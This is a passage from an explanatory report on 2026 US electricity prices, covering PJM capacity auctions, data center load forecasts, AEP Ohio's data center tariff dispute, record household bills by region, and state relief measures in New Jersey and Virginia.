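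The group complains that AEP used the tariff to raise its forecast. AEP multiplied the 13,023 megawatts by 85%, the highest billing minimum in the tariff, to get the 11.1 gigawatts it gave PJM. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association calculated that this raises the forecast by more than 40% per data center. The increase is only 21% when compared with the 70% that PJM normally assumes. Still, the 85% is a billing rule and doesn't show how much power a data center will use. PUCO's staff also found some double-counting in AEP Ohio's forecast in March 2026, News From The States reported. AEP Ohio told Utility Dive that it was changing its forecasts to include only demand that data center owners had signed for.

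A high forecast can raise a factory's capacity charge by helping to keep the auction price at the cap and by increasing the growth factor that the utility applies to the factory's own use. In the 10-megawatt example, the growth factor adds about $30,000 a year. Correcting the forecast would lower that amount even if the auction price stayed at the cap.

Other manufacturers worry more about having too little power. Philip Bell, president of the Steel Manufacturers Association, told CUNY that the industry faces a "structural shortage of firm energy." An electric steel mill could suffer more from a demand forecast that is too low than from one that is too high, since a shortage would bring both high prices and interruptions. Many industrial groups therefore support requiring data centers to bring their own power, which would add supply without relying on the forecast.

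The data center industry accepts that its growth has strained the grid but also blames plant closures and transmission limits. Aaron Tinjum of the Data Center Coalition told Reuters that data centers are forcing decisions "that we were always going to have to face." Power plant owners benefit from the high capacity price, and the usual argument for it is that developers won't build new plants without it.

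Manufacturers also want to be exempt from rules written for data centers. Charlotte Pipe and Foundry has an iron foundry that uses 72 megawatts in a part of North Carolina outside PJM. That is above both the 25-megawatt threshold in AEP Ohio's tariff and the 50-megawatt threshold in PJM's plan to cut power during shortages. The company doesn't oppose data centers, but it wants any threshold in North Carolina set high enough to exclude its foundry.

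AEP Ohio's tariff avoids this problem by applying only to data centers, but industrial customers disagreed about it. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's energy group joined Microsoft, Amazon, Google and the power producer Constellation in proposing different terms, while the Ohio Energy Group, which represents large industrial customers, supported AEP Ohio's version (PUCO, 2025). PUCO chose AEP Ohio's version, reasoning that data centers "pose a different type of risk" from other customers, as quoted by EPRI, a research institute for the power industry.

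The Ohio Manufacturers' Association appealed to the Ohio Supreme Court in November 2025. In the association's *OMA Takes PUCO to Ohio Supreme Court Over Discriminatory Energy Tariff* (2025), Augsburger warned that the decision set a precedent that regulators could use against manufacturers. The state's consumer advocate defended the tariff in a March 2026 brief, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026). The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. Other manufacturers' groups are asking federal and state regulators to treat data centers as a separate class, and a victory for the association could make that harder in Ohio.

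## Record household electricity bills in 2026

Household electricity bills also reached a record in 2026, although most rose by a smaller percentage than bills at factories such as Belden Brick's. The record is in nominal dollars, and Americans have paid more in the past when bills are adjusted for inflation. PJM's capacity price explains much of the 2025 increase in New Jersey bills, but considerably less of the national increase.

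### Which figures are at a record

In the November edition of its *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026), the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) expects households to pay an average of 18.2 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2026. That is 5.8% more than in 2025 and 38% more than in 2020. Using EIA data, the Joint Economic Committee of Congress put the average household's bill for 2025 at $1,810, or about $151 a month. The same amount of electricity would cost about $160 a month at the 2026 price.

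| | 2020 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average price (cents per kilowatt-hour) | 13.15 | 17.2 | 18.2 |
| Average price in 2025 dollars | 16.4 | 17.2 | 17.7 |
| Average monthly bill | $117 | $151 | about $160 |
| Average monthly bill in 2025 dollars | $146 | $151 | about $155 |

Assuming 3% inflation in 2026, the real price of electricity has risen by about 8% since 2020 and the real household bill by about 6%.

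The claim in the newsletter Foundations of Energy that households are paying record prices even after inflation is plausible for this century but not for a longer period. US Inflation Calculator's *Inflation Adjusted Electricity Prices* lists a 1979 price of 5 cents per kilowatt-hour, or about 22 cents in 2025 dollars. The average monthly bill is not at a record after inflation either. It was higher in 2010, at about $111, or $163 in 2025 dollars, because households used more electricity then.

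Electricity bills peak in summer, and the average US household electricity bill reached an all-time high of $217 in July 2026, according to Heatmap's *Electricity Bills Were Higher Than Ever in July* (2026), which used data the news site compiles with MIT. The July 2025 average was $215. The increase of less than 1% was smaller than inflation, so the July 2026 bill was slightly lower in real terms than the one a year earlier.

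Household spending on electricity rose more in August, mostly because of the weather. The average residential price was 3.4% higher than in August 2025, and households bought 7.9% more electricity, according to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026). Together these raised spending by 11.6%, and greater use accounted for more than two-thirds of the increase. In Maryland, a measure of how much cooling buildings need was 72% higher than a year earlier.

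### Bills in PJM states and elsewhere

The May edition of EIA's *Short-Term Energy Outlook* (2026) compares average monthly bills for June through August by region. Its 2026 figures are forecasts made before the hot summer.

| Region | 2021 | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Price increase, 2021 to 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Middle Atlantic (New Jersey, New York, Pennsylvania) | $144 | $197 | $214 | 51% |
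| South Atlantic (Delaware to Florida) | $156 | $198 | $213 | 35% |
| East North Central (includes Illinois and Ohio) | $134 | $169 | $176 | 36% |
| New England | $149 | $199 | $211 | 39% |
| West South Central (Texas and its neighbors) | $164 | $211 | $225 | 27% |
| Pacific | $141 | $164 | $173 | 37% |
| United States | $148 | $185 | $197 | 32% |

PJM covers only parts of the first three regions, so the table is a rough guide. Prices have risen fastest in the Middle Atlantic, but households around Texas still have the highest summer bills. They pay 14.9 cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with 25.3 in the Middle Atlantic, but use almost 80% more electricity.

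Large increases also occurred outside PJM. In Tennessee, which is almost entirely outside PJM, the average annual bill rose by $250 (14.5%) in 2025, according to the Joint Economic Committee. It rose by $170 (9.8%) in Pennsylvania and $130 (7.3%) in Virginia, which PJM serves, and by $100 (5.8%) nationwide. West Virginia is also in PJM, but its increase of 5.4% was below the national average.

Price increases in PJM states stood out more the following winter. Facilities Dive (2026), using EIA data, reported that the average price for all customers, including businesses, was 26.3% higher in February 2026 than a year earlier in Virginia, 21.9% higher in Ohio and 19.5% higher in Pennsylvania. The national increase was 9%. By August, the largest increases were in Hawaii, Georgia and Washington, D.C., of which only D.C. is in PJM.

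The change is partly due to the dates being compared. The steepest rise in PJM's capacity price reached bills in June 2025, so it was included in February 2026 bills but not in those from February 2025. August 2025 and August 2026 bills both included it, so it no longer counted as a year-over-year increase, though customers were still paying it. Bills in several PJM states continued to set records in dollars. In July 2026, the average bill reached $216 in Delaware, according to Heatmap, and nearly $200 in Columbus, Ohio, according to *Electric bills hit new highs across Ohio, state data shows* (Zuckerman, 2026).

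### What a bill pays for in Virginia and New Jersey

Dominion's customers in Virginia had an average bill of about $259 in July 2026, of which Heatmap attributes $155 to generation. Fuel cost about $53. If the generation figure includes fuel, as it presumably does, the bill divides roughly like this:

- Fuel: $53, up $12 from July 2025
- Other generation costs, including power plants and capacity: $102, up $19
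- Transmission, distribution, taxes and other charges: $104

Fuel accounts for $12, or almost 40%, of the $31 increase in generation charges. Dominion raised its fuel charge in July to recover about $1 billion in additional costs. The other $19 comes partly from higher base rates and possibly from more air conditioning use.

PJM capacity costs are probably a small part of the $102. The state estimates that moving all of Dominion's net capacity costs to its largest customers would save a typical household only $5.52 a month. Dominion owns many power plants, and their earnings from PJM's auctions offset much of what the company pays for capacity.

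New Jersey households are far more exposed. Their utilities buy power for customers who have not chosen another supplier, through a state auction called Basic Generation Service. The winning suppliers pass on their capacity costs, and Lahvis and colleagues found that these contracts have generally given households little long-term protection from a rise in those costs. The capacity price in New Jersey jumped from $53.60 per megawatt-day to $269.92 in June 2025. For a household that needs 2.5 kilowatts of accredited capacity, the monthly cost at each auction price would be:

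| From June | Capacity price ($ per megawatt-day) | Monthly cost | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 53.60 | $4.08 | |
| 2025 | 269.92 | $20.53 | +$16.45 |
| 2026 | 329.17 | $25.03 | +$4.51 |
| 2027 | 333.44 | $25.36 | +$0.32 |
| 2028 | 325.00 | $24.71 | −$0.64 |

New Jersey's ratepayer advocate, Brian Lipman, expected the average bill to rise by more than $20 a month in June 2025, according to Advertiser-News South's *Electricity prices to rise this summer*. Capacity could account for up to four-fifths of a $20 increase. The share is probably somewhat lower, because under PJM's old plant ratings customers had to buy more accredited megawatts in 2024 than the table assumes.

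New Jersey bills hardly changed in June 2026, although the table would suggest another increase of about $4.50. The average monthly bill was due to fall by $3.23 at PSE&G, the state's largest utility, and by $1.17 at Rockland Electric, while rising by 22 cents at Atlantic City Electric and $2.23 at JCP&L, NJ Spotlight News reported. Suppliers in the state auction sign three-year contracts, so each year's auction replaces only about a third of the supply. In July 2025, PSE&G had predicted a nearly flat bill, partly because its existing supply was expensive, according to NJBIZ's *Auction prices spike*. The state's regulator also expected a much smaller effect on bills than the year before, and gave some of the credit to its own lobbying for rule changes (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2025).

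How much the auction affects a household's bill therefore depends on who owns the power plants and when the household's supplier signed contracts. The market monitor attributes $29.4 billion of capacity costs in four auctions to data centers. By the same method, data centers would account for about $11 of the New Jersey household's $25 in 2026/2027. The amount for a Dominion customer would be much smaller, even though Dominion's territory has far more data centers.

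### What has driven prices nationally

The most detailed national evidence comes from *Factors Impacting Retail Electricity Prices in the United States* (Wiser, Barbose and colleagues, 2026), a study by the federal Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory and the consulting firm Brattle. It compared price changes across states with changes in demand, utility spending, fuel costs and state policy. The study found that, after adjusting for inflation, the average price for all customers in 2025 was only 3% higher than in 2019 and 6% lower than in 2010. Some states still had large increases.

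Where prices rose, spending on transmission and distribution was a major cause. Utilities were replacing old equipment, repairing storm damage, protecting lines from wildfires and expanding their networks as equipment became more expensive. According to EUCI, a study by the consumer group PowerLines found that residential electricity costs had risen by nearly 30% since 2021, and that transmission and distribution contributed more to the increase than generation. But PJM's high capacity prices reached bills only in June 2025, so they had little effect on a comparison that starts in 2021.

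State policy usually has a smaller effect. Wiser and colleagues estimate that requirements to buy renewable power add an average of about 0.25 cents per kilowatt-hour, or $2.25 a month for a household that uses 900 kilowatt-hours. In some states they add more than a cent per kilowatt-hour. Payments to customers with rooftop solar can add up to 2 cents per kilowatt-hour in California, because other customers cover more of the grid's fixed costs.

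Natural gas prices and weather explain many of the sudden changes. In November 2025 the benchmark gas price was 88.5% higher than a year earlier, Utility Dive reported. Winter Storm Fern and a hot July then pushed up power prices. EIA's October 2026 *Short-Term Energy Outlook* forecast that wholesale energy prices in PJM would be 41% higher in 2026 than in 2025, the largest increase of any region EIA tracks. It also forecast that prices would fall 7% in 2027 if the winter is closer to average, which would still leave them about 31% above the 2025 level.

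Cheaper gas is unlikely to bring household electricity prices down soon. EIA expects power plants to pay 19% less for gas in 2027, but it forecasts another increase in the average residential price, to 18.7 cents per kilowatt-hour. Utilities are still recovering earlier fuel costs and asking for more money for their networks. They entered 2026 with $14 billion in pending requests for rate increases, according to EUCI. A July report from Berkeley Lab found that regulators approved 64% of the dollar value of such requests over the past five years (Martucci, 2026, *Retail electric rate increases outpace inflation with prices set to rise higher*). At that rate, customers would pay about $9 billion of the $14 billion.

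Sadasivam and Aldern (2026), in *What's behind your eye-popping power bill?*, examined the country region by region and concluded that the main cause of high bills depends on where a household lives, and that data centers were probably not yet the main cause nationally by early 2026. This is consistent with the monitor's estimate, which covers one part of the bill in one region.

### How growing demand can lower prices in one place and raise them in PJM

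Wiser and colleagues also found that prices have tended to fall in states with growing demand and rise in states with shrinking demand. Much of a utility's cost is fixed. A power line costs about the same whether it is half full or nearly full, so selling more electricity spreads that cost over more kilowatt-hours. Prices can also fall without growth. Rhodium Group's *Caught in the Current* (2026) found that the average US price fell by 9% after inflation between 2010 and 2020, when demand was mostly flat. Cheap gas was a major reason for that decline. Rhodium Group also describes a state where oil and gas companies and other businesses used more power, and utilities kept prices low by making better use of existing equipment.

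Wiser and colleagues single out PJM as the exception. Two imaginary utilities in PJM illustrate the difference. Each sells 10 million megawatt-hours a year, spends $1 billion on its wires and needs 2,000 megawatts of capacity. Data centers then add 2 million megawatt-hours a year of steady demand at the first utility, which spends another $100 million on wires and needs about 230 more megawatts of capacity. The second utility's sales, wires spending and capacity needs stay the same. In this example, data center growth across the region also raises the capacity price from $200 to $325 per megawatt-day, roughly the effect the monitor estimated for the July 2026 auction.

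| Change in average cost per megawatt-hour | Utility with data centers | Utility without them |
|---|---|---|
| Wires | −$8.30 | $0 |
| Capacity | +$7.40 | +$9.10 |
| Total | −$0.90 | +$9.10 |

The first utility's average cost falls slightly because it saves a little more on wires than it pays in extra capacity costs. The second utility saves nothing on wires but still pays the higher capacity price, which adds about $8 a month to the bill of a household using 900 kilowatt-hours. In a state outside PJM where utilities own enough spare plants, the first utility could have kept most of its $8.30 saving.

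The result depends on the region having too little capacity. In a surplus, the same data centers might barely have raised the auction price, and the saving on wires would have outweighed the increase. The result also depends on how much new equipment the data centers need. If the first utility had to spend $300 million on wires instead of $100 million, its wires would cost more per megawatt-hour than before.

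A lower average electricity price doesn't guarantee lower household bills. Large data centers often connect to high-voltage lines and contribute little to the cost of the local network, so regulators decide how much households benefit. Foundations of Energy notes that commercial and industrial customers pay less than their historical peaks after inflation, and attributes the gap between them and households mainly to how utilities divide the cost of delivering power.

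### What the July 2026 auction means for bills from June 2028

The July 2026 auction set a price of $325, 2.5% lower than in the previous auction, so it does not by itself raise bills. It keeps the capacity charge near the level customers will already be paying. In the New Jersey example, the charge falls by 64 cents a month in June 2028 if the household's obligation stays at 2.5 kilowatts.

The actual decrease will probably be smaller. PJM's total capacity cost is $16.4 billion in both years, and PJM expects the combined peak demand of customers in its auctions to be about 2,000 megawatts higher in the second year. Dividing the same cost over that larger peak lowers the charge by about 1%, or 25 cents a month for this household.

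If PJM bought all 6,831 missing megawatts outside the auction at its price limit and spread the extra charges over everyone who pays for capacity, the household would owe about 86 cents more a month. That would more than cancel the decrease, although most of the new plants would open after 2028. The price cap has a much larger effect. At the $554.72 price PJM calculated for an auction without a cap, the household would have paid about $42 a month for capacity, $17 more than under the cap.

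Changes in energy and power line costs could also easily outweigh a 25-cent change. Dominion's fuel charge alone added $12 to the average July bill in one year.

### Relief for households

A third of US households spend more than 5% of their income on electricity, according to Wiser and colleagues, although electricity's share of total US household spending is close to the lowest on record. A Pennsylvania household that paid the state's average 2025 bill of $1,910 spent more than 5% of its income on electricity if it earned less than $38,200. For a household earning $38,200, the $170 increase that year was about 0.4% of income.

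New Jersey's governor, Mikie Sherrill, declared a state of emergency on utility costs on January 20, 2026, the day she took office. She ordered regulators to give all households bill credits to offset increases in electricity supply costs from June 1 (New Jersey Board of Public Utilities, 2026). Three weeks later, the state's auction produced almost no increase in those costs. Offsetting the average change would take monthly credits of $2.23 at JCP&L, 22 cents at Atlantic City Electric, and nothing at the two utilities whose bills were due to fall. "The pain is still there, but at least we're not increasing it," Lipman said in WHYY's *New Jersey ratepayers will catch a break on electricity prices*. The credits offset only new increases in supply costs, so they do not reverse the increase of more than $20 from the year before.

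Virginia's regulators approved a smaller rate increase for 2026 and 2027 than Dominion requested. A typical household will pay about $6 a month less than it would have under the request.

New Jersey also passed a law in 2026 to make data centers bear more of the costs and risks of serving them. The law lets data center owners offset new demand by paying other customers to use less electricity when supplies are tight, according to Lahvis and colleagues. But New Jersey buys capacity in the same auction as its neighbors, so its households will still pay more if data centers in Ohio or Virginia keep the regional price high.
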